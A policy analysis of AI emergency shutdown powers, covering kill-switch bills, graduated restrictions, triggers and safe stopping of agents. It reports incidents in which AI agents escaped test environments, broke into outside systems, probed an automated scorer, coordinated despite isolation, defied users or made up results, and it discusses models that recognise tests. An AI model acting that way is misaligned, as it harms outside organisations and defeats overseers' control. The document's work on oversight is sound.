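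The bill has no compensation clause either. The company and its customers would each bear their own lost revenue, whether or not the order turned out to be justified. The bill also doesn't protect the company from breach-of-contract lawsuits for obeying the order. Like the June letter, an order under the bill would have no time limit, and as Perez points out, the bill sets no conditions for resuming operation.

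### The British amendment

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. A proposed amendment there, new clause 12 (NC12), covers several matters missing from Lieu's bill. It would require ministers who used its emergency power to report to Parliament within seven days. It also provides for drills and restart conditions, and would let the High Court grant relief, including compensation.

The drills could be the most useful of these. Texas utilities had never practised for a cut as large as the one they faced in 2021, and an AI company that has never switched off its main model on instruction may run into similar surprises. Restart conditions would give a company a definite goal, which Anthropic lacked at first in June. The possibility of compensation might also make ministers more careful, though too much concern about the cost could delay an urgent order.

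The British government rejected the idea in September 2026, then put forward an amendment of its own in October.

### Prospects in Congress

Lieu introduced the American bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, two days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

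Lieu's bill may have a better chance next year. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, and they will control the chamber from January. But the bill is competing for attention with the FRONTIER Act, and the two bills' sponsors have disagreed over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Lieu would accept federal standards only as a minimum that states could exceed. In November Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws. This brings the two sides closer, but the revised text hasn't appeared.

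## How an AI service could be slowed step by step

Short of switching a model off, an AI company can suspend one account, block one kind of answer, slow the service for every user or move everyone to an older model. Anthropic had most of these controls in June 2026, but nobody had agreed in advance which to use first, and both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline on the evening of the order.

The idea of preparing such steps in advance goes back to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a framework from the think tank IAPS. They argued that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that a model can become more dangerous after release as people connect it to new tools. Companies already prepare for break-ins that get past their cyber defences, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted AI developers to prepare in the same way. They sorted the available measures into five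 groups:

- restrictions on users, either by blocking some or by keeping only those on an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as how many requests a user can send in an hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering out dangerous answers;
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from outside tools;
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting its power or destroying it.

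A developer can combine these measures to suit the danger. The framework also covers preparation, monitoring and the return to service. O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly for developers, however, and did not settle how to divide the authority to act. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats the same measures as one layer of defence among several and says they depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging.

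Perez used two language models to sort about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes and fraud, somebody usually had the practical means to step in but no clear authority to do so. With agents and physical machines such as cars, the practical means were mostly missing. The database collects cases of harm, so it probably leaves out many systems that somebody stopped early.

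### Where to restrict a running model

The table goes from the narrowest point of control to the broadest. The times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Point of control | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account or pattern of use | Developer, or the cloud company that sold the access | Seconds to minutes | That customer's requests | Everyone else's |
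| One capability or tool | Developer; the customer, for tools on its own machines | Minutes to tighten a filter, weeks to build one | Answers on one subject, or one kind of action | The rest of the model |
| Request rate | Whoever sets the limits for that product | Minutes | Heavy use | Light use |
| Customer group or region | Developer or cloud company | Hours, if their records already separate the group | Access for that group | Everyone else's access |
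| Whole model | Developer, together with every cloud company that offers it | Hours | All inference on the model | Other models, and any copies outside the developer's control |
| Data centre | Data-centre operator or electricity utility | Minutes | Everything on the site | The same model at other sites |

Suspending an account is the most precise measure, but the developer often can't see who is using it. A company that sells a tutoring app may send a million students' requests through one account. If one student misuses the model, the developer has to suspend the whole app or ask the company to find the student.

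Developers already restrict capabilities in normal operation. From the day of its release, Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Perez. Making such a filter stricter takes little time, but it also blocks more harmless requests. If the model browses the web through the developer's servers, the developer can switch that off at once. Tools on the customer's own machines, which many agents use, are harder to control because the model only writes a command and the customer's software carries it out. The developer can stop the model from writing such commands but can't cancel one the customer's software has already received.

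Rate limits help most against misuse that needs many requests. Suppose attackers need a model to examine 200,000 pieces of code, one per request, to find a serious flaw. They would finish in 50 minutes at 4,000 requests a minute, but would need almost three and a half days at 40 a minute. If they opened ten accounts, they would need only a little over eight hours, so the developer also has to slow the opening of new accounts. A rate limit is useless against somebody who needs only one answer, such as instructions for making a toxin.

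A restriction by region or customer group works only if the company can tell which users it covers. OpenAI was able to block users in Italy in 2023, after the country's data protection regulator objected to ChatGPT, because internet addresses usually reveal a user's country, although determined users can disguise them. There is no similar way to detect a user's nationality, which is why the June order ended in a complete withdrawal.

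Cloud companies and other compute providers can act on a model without its developer, but only the developer can restrict individual features. O'Brien and colleagues note that these providers bill by chip-hours, so they know which customers rent the most computing power, and that they may be able to remove a model entirely. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready various controls were for use. They saw no technical obstacle to controls at the data-centre level, and gave the lowest rating to software that monitors chip activity and to controls built into the chips.

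A government that doesn't trust the developer would therefore have to rely on the controls that do the most collateral damage. NC12, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them, the two broadest points in the table.

### An example sequence

The following sequence is invented, and no company or government has adopted it. Suppose a developer learns on a Monday morning that its leading model can write code to take over a pump controller used in thousands of waterworks. The controller's manufacturer has a fix, but the water companies need ten days to install it.

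1. Heightened monitoring. The developer's security team searches recent requests for signs that anyone has already used the technique, and starts keeping fuller records. It tells the government and the cloud companies that offer the model. Users notice nothing.
2. Restriction of the capability. By the afternoon, the developer has tightened its filters to block all requests about industrial controllers. This also blocks water engineers with ordinary questions. The developer exempts a few security teams it has vetted, so that they can test the repair.
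3. Rate limits. Some attackers disguise their requests well enough to get through. The developer and the cloud companies cut new and unverified customers to a tenth of their normal rate and stop them from starting agents.
4. Fallback model. The filters keep failing, so the developer moves ordinary users to an older model, after checking that it can't write the same code. Hospitals, emergency services and other protected users keep the main model under closer monitoring.
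5. Full pause. Attackers take over a protected user's account. The government orders the developer and every cloud company to stop inference on the main model, and the protected users switch to their own backups. The developer preserves the weights and the records.
6. Staged return. The developer builds a better filter, and independent testers try to defeat it. Once the government has approved the results, protected users get the main model back, followed by vetted businesses and then everyone else. The developer watches for new attacks for several days before each further stage.

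The developer could take the first four steps without an order if the cloud companies cooperate. Most incidents would probably end at the second or third step. In June, Anthropic solved its problem with a measure like the second step, but only after the model had gone through the fifth.

The order of the steps must depend on the danger. If a single answer can cause harm, the developer should skip the rate limits. If the model itself is acting against its operators, those responsible should probably go straight to a pause, just as grid operators can skip to forced disconnection when frequency falls too fast.

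Some failures also happen too quickly for managers to meet before acting. O'Brien and colleagues cite a software fault that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour in 2012. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a service automatically closes to all but essential users when customers mark more than 3 per cent of its answers as unsatisfactory. It is night, and the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The security team leader on duty then shuts the model down completely, using authority granted by the company's plan. Texas gives its grid operators the same kind of authority over forced outages.

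The fourth step works only if the fallback model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues' imaginary company refuses to bring back an older model until it has checked it for the same behaviour. In June, a fallback might not have helped, since even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5.

The fallback model also needs chips. The developer can reuse those that ran the main model, but older models are sometimes less efficient. If the older model handles only 60 per cent as many requests per chip, two in five requests at busy times would have to wait or fail. The developer would need spare chips or would have to decide whose requests come first.

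### The harm a stop can do

Many people and businesses already rely on these services. Perez describes the June dispute as one over stopping a service used by hundreds of millions. Many businesses also build the models into their own products, and their customers may not know which model they depend on until it stops.

Accidental outages give some idea of what happens when an AI service stops working. In June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT and the company's API failed for many users for more than ten hours. A model can also fail while it is still online. In February 2024 GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and OpenAI took about seven hours to fix it. A company that can quickly move its users to an earlier version of a model would be better prepared for both faults like this and emergencies.

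The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted much longer, but most customers could switch to one of Anthropic's older models or to a rival's. An order covering all the leading models would take away those alternatives, so past outages are a poor guide to the harm a general pause would do.

Stopping a model becomes harder the longer it has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had built on either by then. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists growing dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI, but the point also matters to people who oppose a halt, because officials will hesitate to order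 even a justified pause if it would close hospitals.

### Stopping an agent halfway

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can do damage, as can letting it continue. Suppose a company uses an agent to move 50,000 customer records to a new database by copying each record, updating it and then deleting the original. If the developer cuts off the model halfway through, some records exist in two versions and others have lost their links to past orders. If the agent was instead paying suppliers, its replacement might pay some of them twice.

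Chemical plants have a similar problem. As Perez explains, an abrupt stop can cause the very leak that operators are trying to prevent, so they shut a plant down in a set order. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that laws rarely specify what such a state is. For an agent, a reasonable definition would be that:

- it has no step half finished;
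- it no longer has working passwords or permissions;
- a log shows what it has done;
- somebody at the customer's company knows that it has stopped and can take over.

Customers can prepare for this by having agents work in small batches that the software either completes or undoes entirely, as banks do with transfers. The developer can help by stopping agents in stages. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes an agent's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which reduces its permissions or its access to tools. After a soft stop, an agent might still be able to finish or undo its current batch but not start another. Five minutes later, the developer could impose a hard stop.

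An agent that is attacking somebody shouldn't get those five minutes, and it may not cooperate. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate in the July incident, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No order to the developer could have stopped those agents in time, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose they were.

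A safe stop can't depend on the agent obeying an instruction to stop. The service that issues its passwords, the network it uses and the systems it connects to all need to be able to block it. These controls also work when nobody yet knows which company's model is responsible. But they can leave work half finished, so customers need good records even if they trust their agents.

### Protected users and their backups

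O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers keep an approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, who would keep their access when others lose it. In principle, AI companies can do this more precisely than utilities because they can exempt a single account, while a utility often has to keep a whole circuit connected to protect one hospital.

The hospital may not have its own account with the developer. It might use a records system from a software company that sends all its customers' requests to the model together. To protect the hospital's requests, the software company would have to label or separate them before an emergency. The developer would also have to check the labels, since any business would prefer to be on the protected list. Services that need protection could also be left off the list. In Texas, many gas sites that should have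 had protected status in 2021 had never obtained it.

Customers on the protected list can still lose service or receive faulty answers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the company decides against keeping the model available to listed customers because attackers could break into their accounts. In another, listed customers keep their access, but about 15 per cent of the answers they receive are unrelated to their questions because the fault is in the model. The customers who would be harmed most by such failures therefore need their own backup.

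Hospitals already have to keep emergency generators, and a legislature could require similar backups for AI. The backup might be an older model, ordinary software or trained staff. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing this duty into contracts, but recognise that some customers would ignore it or prepare badly. A regulator could require regular tests, such as having a hospital switch off the AI for an afternoon.

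Such tests would reveal problems that are easy to miss in a written plan. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and a backup may fail outright on long documents that the main model can handle. The main model and its backup may run in the same data centre, even if they come from different companies. If thousands of businesses have named the same rival company as their backup, it may not have enough chips to serve them all at once. Staff can also lose the skill to do the work themselves. O'Brien and colleagues think that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the use of AI than to rely on a backup.

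Requiring backups costs money even in years without an emergency. But it makes the harsher steps less harmful and protects customers from ordinary faults, which are much more common than government orders.

### Copies and services out of reach

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable once people have their own copies. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download in under two and a half hours. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Even if a developer deleted a model and asked everyone else to do the same, nobody could verify that all the copies were gone.

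Open copies can also weaken the controls on closed models. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to devise attacks that get past another company's filters faster than the company can repair them. If a government restricted only that company's model, people could still use the leaked one to devise more attacks.

The problem is smaller for uses that need a lot of computing power. One person can run a downloaded model on a few chips, but running thousands of agents at once takes many more. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The owners of those data centres could identify who is running a dangerous copy and turn it off. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers behind a website that sells illegal drugs, which takes the site offline even if the seller stays anonymous.

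Foreign hosting also limits what a government can shut down. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, points out that a national shutdown order may reach only one part of an AI service, while the model or the backup system is hosted abroad. The June order took effect worldwide because Anthropic is an American company and obeyed it. A British order to close a data centre in Britain would leave the same model running in Virginia, and British users could still reach it unless the government also blocked their access.

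Rival models are the easiest way around a restriction. Customers can often switch within hours, and many already have accounts with several developers. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a cautious company that pulls a dangerous model may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If the rivals' models have the same dangerous ability, an order to one company mainly moves the danger elsewhere. An order would then have to cover every model with that ability, and somebody would have to test rival models quickly to find out which ones have it.

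### Whether a national block is worth having

The British government cited these limits when it rejected an AI kill switch in September 2026. The Cabinet Office argued that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to a BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

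Both are right that Britain couldn't end such a danger by itself. Someone abroad could attack a British power station without accessing the AI from a British address. But some dangers come from systems inside the country. If agents in a British company's network began deleting hospital records, an order that stopped them in Britain would help British hospitals whatever happened elsewhere. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed emergency powers in the House of Lords, called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it can compromise critical infrastructure.

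Slowing the largest services can also delay misuse, even when people can eventually get around the restriction. In the example of the pump controller, the water companies need ten days to install the repair. If attackers who lose access to the leading model need two weeks to get an equally capable one running, a pause would protect nearly every plant. If they can download such a model the same evening, the pause would give the water companies only a few more hours. The case for a pause is therefore strongest when only a few hosted models have the dangerous ability, and officials should check whether this is true before ordering a pause.

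A limited supply of chips would add to the delay, but mostly for ordinary users rather than the attackers a pause is meant to stop. Rivals may not have enough spare capacity to serve a paused model's millions of users, but a small group of attackers needs very little. The shortage would hold attackers back only if they wanted to run agents on a very large scale.

Extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and Britain has done more here than its September refusal suggests. On 12 October, in the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause the government put forward that month would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.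 Officials could use such tests to learn which models share a dangerous ability, although a foreign company might refuse to cooperate.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC another reason for caution, which was that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Developers might well release a model later in a country that can order them to switch it off. Yet Britain lost access to Fable 5 in June without any such law, on the US government's order. Researchers at the University of Surrey have since advised Britain to run leading models locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch", and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. A British minister could also stop models more easily if they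 ran in Britain.

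## What would count as an AI emergency

ERCOT can order outages when its reserves fall below 1,500 megawatts, and anyone can check afterwards whether reserves fell that low. No instrument measures the danger from an AI model in a comparable way. Officials would have to infer it from test results, incident reports and usage records, most of which are held by the companies that run the models.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which are supposed to show whether a model does what its developers want. But it's hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

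Even a model's capabilities have become difficult to measure, though they should be easier to measure than what it might try to do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model can complete about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set the danger level at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had passed it. A grid operator with an equally imprecise gauge might see a reading of 2,000 megawatts of reserves when the true figure was anywhere from about 900 to 11,000.

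*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the problem is getting worse. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and for many of those it has to guess how long a person would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate at which they double moved by less than 10 per cent. A regulator could therefore use the trend to decide when to test models more closely, but shouldn't switch a model off because of a single reading.

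### Five possible triggers

Without a single reliable measure, a law could use several kinds of evidence as a trigger. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Trigger | Speed | False alarms | What it misses | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | Slow | Few | Any danger that officials could still prevent | The company disputes the cause or the size of the damage |
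| Failed capability test | Days or weeks, but possibly before release | Many, since an ability may never cause harm | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | The developer trains for the test, or the model recognises it |
| Bypassed safeguard | Hours | Many | Dangers that don't come from misuse | A rival looks for a flaw and times its report |
| Abnormal usage | Seconds to hours | Very many | Misuse that looks like ordinary work | Attackers spread their requests over many accounts |
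| Conduct the developer did not intend | Hours to months | Depends on how serious the conduct must be | Conduct that nobody notices in the logs | The developer defines its intentions broadly |

A model fails a capability test here when it shows an ability that its developer or a regulator has classed as dangerous. The main advantage of this trigger is that it can occur before anyone is hurt. But someone has to set the threshold and decide whether the model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

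Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the company's threshold for the automation of AI research. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Thresholds sometimes need revising, as ERCOT's did in 2023, but a company shouldn't be able to change the trigger for an order against itself.

A bypassed safeguard can trigger an order quickly. In June, the Commerce Department sent its letter less than a day after Amazon reported a jailbreak. But testers find jailbreaks in nearly every model, so this trigger needs a further condition, such as evidence that the bypass gives attackers an ability they can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's later tests suggested that the June jailbreak would not have met that condition.

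Usage records are even faster, but dangerous users are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million accounts belong to attackers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would raise 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Such an alarm might justify reviewing an account or briefly suspending it, but not pausing the service for everyone.

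Unintended conduct is better evidence because it shows what a model has done, not just what it could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

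Such conduct can still go unnoticed for a long time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in its own files only in August, about seven months later, while assembling records for METR. It then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, although a model reviewing the work of related models may share their blind spots.

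### What stopped harmful systems in the past

Even clear evidence of harm has seldom led anyone to stop an AI system, according to Perez's study of past incidents. Perez took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, and set aside 80 to develop a coding scheme. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified the remaining 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

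In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the harm before it was complete. Withdrawing a product after that point did not count as stopping the harm. Of the other 241 incidents, the companies themselves stopped 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic cut-offs, the nearest equivalent of a grid's relays, stopped only 32.

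Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972. In 340 of them, somebody had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the remaining 632, either the legal authority or the technology was missing.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
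| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, the legal share was just 14 per cent. But that figure comes from 35 incidents, and most of the 30 that lacked the technology involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of agent that now worries governments. It found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

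The study also probably misses many cases in which somebody quietly stopped a system in time, because its database contains reported harms. Perez classified deepfakes spread through online platforms as a legal gap, which raises the legal share for everything except physical harm. The two models initially agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez resolved their disagreements, and also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, changing five. The exact split between legal and technical gaps is therefore less certain than the finding that most of these harms continued without being stopped.

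### The trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill would fill part of the legal gap, but under the text from the US House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only for the graduated measures that the department must consider when it writes rules on what companies must be able to do. That passage doesn't let the Secretary order those measures.

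In the earlier pump controller example, the Secretary couldn't order a restriction just because the developer had discovered what its model could do. If attackers then took over waterworks, the Secretary might be able to treat the attack as conduct the developer didn't intend, but couldn't order a restriction until the attack had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

Those thresholds would be hard to apply during an emergency. Investigators may need weeks to estimate economic losses or establish that a model caused a death. The bill also doesn't specify whether separate deaths count together. If a chatbot gave the same fatal medical advice to ten people in different cities, the company could argue that these were ten incidents, each below the limit.

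The other grounds for an order, such as loss of control, require no minimum level of harm. Loss of control means the model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, and the listed examples include changing operational rules without authorisation. An office agent that gave itself access to an extra folder to finish a report might qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in that case, but a company would find it hard to predict what might lead to an order.

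Lieu's bill doesn't require the danger to be continuing either, so an incident that ended months ago could still count. The court in the Campbell case read the American energy law as requiring a danger that calls for immediate action, and the bill could include the same condition.

### The July incident under the bill

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had searched for the answers. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, quoted by Perez, concluded that their activity seemed aimed more at finding out how the automated scorer worked.

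The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*. That is three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as involved. These dates don't fit the account in Stan (2026), *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, which presents the incident as the reason for the bill. The sponsors cited the breach when they launched the bill on 23 July, so it helped them promote a text they had already drafted.

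It's unclear whether that text would have covered the incident. Nobody died, and the known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models. The Secretary would therefore have had to rely on one of the grounds without a harm threshold, most likely loss of control.

OpenAI could have answered that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which doesn't describe an attack on another company's servers. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of a single test. The government could have replied that the test legally ended when the agents left the environment built for it. A court might prefer OpenAI's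 reading, but the government's makes more sense, since otherwise a developer could avoid the law by calling any risky use of an agent a test.

The definition of loss of control is also hard to apply because it depends on the model's goal. If the agents were trying to solve the problem OpenAI had given them, their goal was intended but their means were unacceptable. If they were trying to work out how to fool the scorer, the goal itself was unintended. The Secretary would have had to choose between these accounts within days, but the joint investigation took until late August.

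One of the models was also an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The bill applies to companies that sell access to a powerful model. OpenAI does, but the text is unclear on whether a company covered because of one model is also covered for another that has no customers.

Even a valid order would have come too late to stop the attack, though it might have helped preserve evidence. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident. A simple amendment would settle the main question by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a test affects an outside system or person. The AISI runs and Anthropic's four incidents also took place during tests, so the exclusion as written could leave out some of the best warnings.

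### Who would see the warning signs

The July incident also shows that evidence can be scattered across companies. Hugging Face saw tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' records, and says its security team also noticed unusual activity. It still took days to connect the activity each company had seen. An official monitoring only one of the companies would have lacked the other's evidence.

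The bill's reporting duty would help only a little. The 15-day deadline starts only when a company learns of a covered incident, which may be long after an attack if the company doesn't know its model was involved. The duty doesn't apply to victims that aren't covered companies. A federal law could require a quick first notice, like the 24-hour warnings in California and New York, even if the company knows little, followed by a full report. It could also give victims and cloud companies somewhere to report an attack by an unknown agent, so that officials could ask every large developer to check its records.

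METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has already collected 44 cases in which large developers' agents defied users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results. A shared record would also let regulators estimate, before putting a proposed trigger into law, how often it would go off.

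On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also provided company hardware and office space, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, though it could redact non-public information from it, according to METR's November review.

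METR had reason to want more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company block publication. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

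These doubts count against any trigger that relies only on a company's own alarms. As models become more capable, their limitations will offer less protection, so detection will matter more. If a company's monitoring misses an incident, the company won't report it and officials will have nothing to act on.

Embedded evaluators can reduce that problem, but they aren't yet dependable enough to supply a legal trigger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, since a company could withdraw access just when the evaluators found something alarming. A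 law could make access compulsory and treat its sudden withdrawal as a warning sign.

### Short orders on thin evidence

Regulators in other fields sometimes act before they have firm proof. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes, as Perez notes. Waiting for the full investigation would have risked a third crash.

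How much evidence officials need should depend on how much the order would cost. In a simple model, a pause is worth ordering if:

p × H > c × t

- p is the chance that the suspected danger is real.
- H is the harm the pause would prevent if it is.
- c is the cost of the pause per day.
- t is its length in days.

Suppose a pause costs users and the company $50 million a day and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. A three-day pause costs $150 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance of danger is above 1.5 per cent. A 90-day pause costs $4.5 billion, so the chance would have to be above 45 per cent. Officials could rarely estimate the chance or size of the harm reliably, so this calculation can't serve as a trigger by itself. But it shows why a longer pause should require stronger evidence of danger.

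A law could apply this reasoning in stages:

- For up to three days, officials would need one sign from a list agreed in advance. Examples are an agent breaking into an outside system, or an independent tester confirming a bypass that gives attackers an ability they can't get from other models. They would use the mildest measure likely to work.
- For up to 15 days, they would also need a written finding that the danger is probably real and continuing, after the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it.
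- For anything longer, they would need tests that outside experts had repeated, and proof that a narrower restriction wouldn't be enough.

On 12 June, officials might have used the first stage to restrict Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity over a weekend. To go further, they would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence that much weaker models could do the same thing. In July, after an attack by an unidentified agent, officials could have ordered every large developer to preserve its records and check whether the agent was its own. The order would have been a very small burden, even if all but one of the companies had nothing to find.

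Short orders can turn into long ones, as the seven consecutive orders for the Campbell coal plant show. Officials should therefore need new evidence for each extension, and shouldn't be able to issue another three-day order on the same facts. The list of signs would also need regular revision, because signs that are rare in this year's models may be common in the next generation.

Lieu's bill already contains much of the wording for such a scheme. Congress could let the Secretary order a system throttled or a capability restricted for a few days on evidence of a "credible risk", and require proof that an incident "has occurred" before a longer shutdown. Congress would also have to add a requirement that the danger is continuing before the longer order could be issued.

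## Who would hold the power over AI, who would be paid and who would review it

Even if a law carefully defines an AI emergency, someone has to decide when one has begun, and American proposals differ on who that should be. Lieu's bill would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers in October would give it to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

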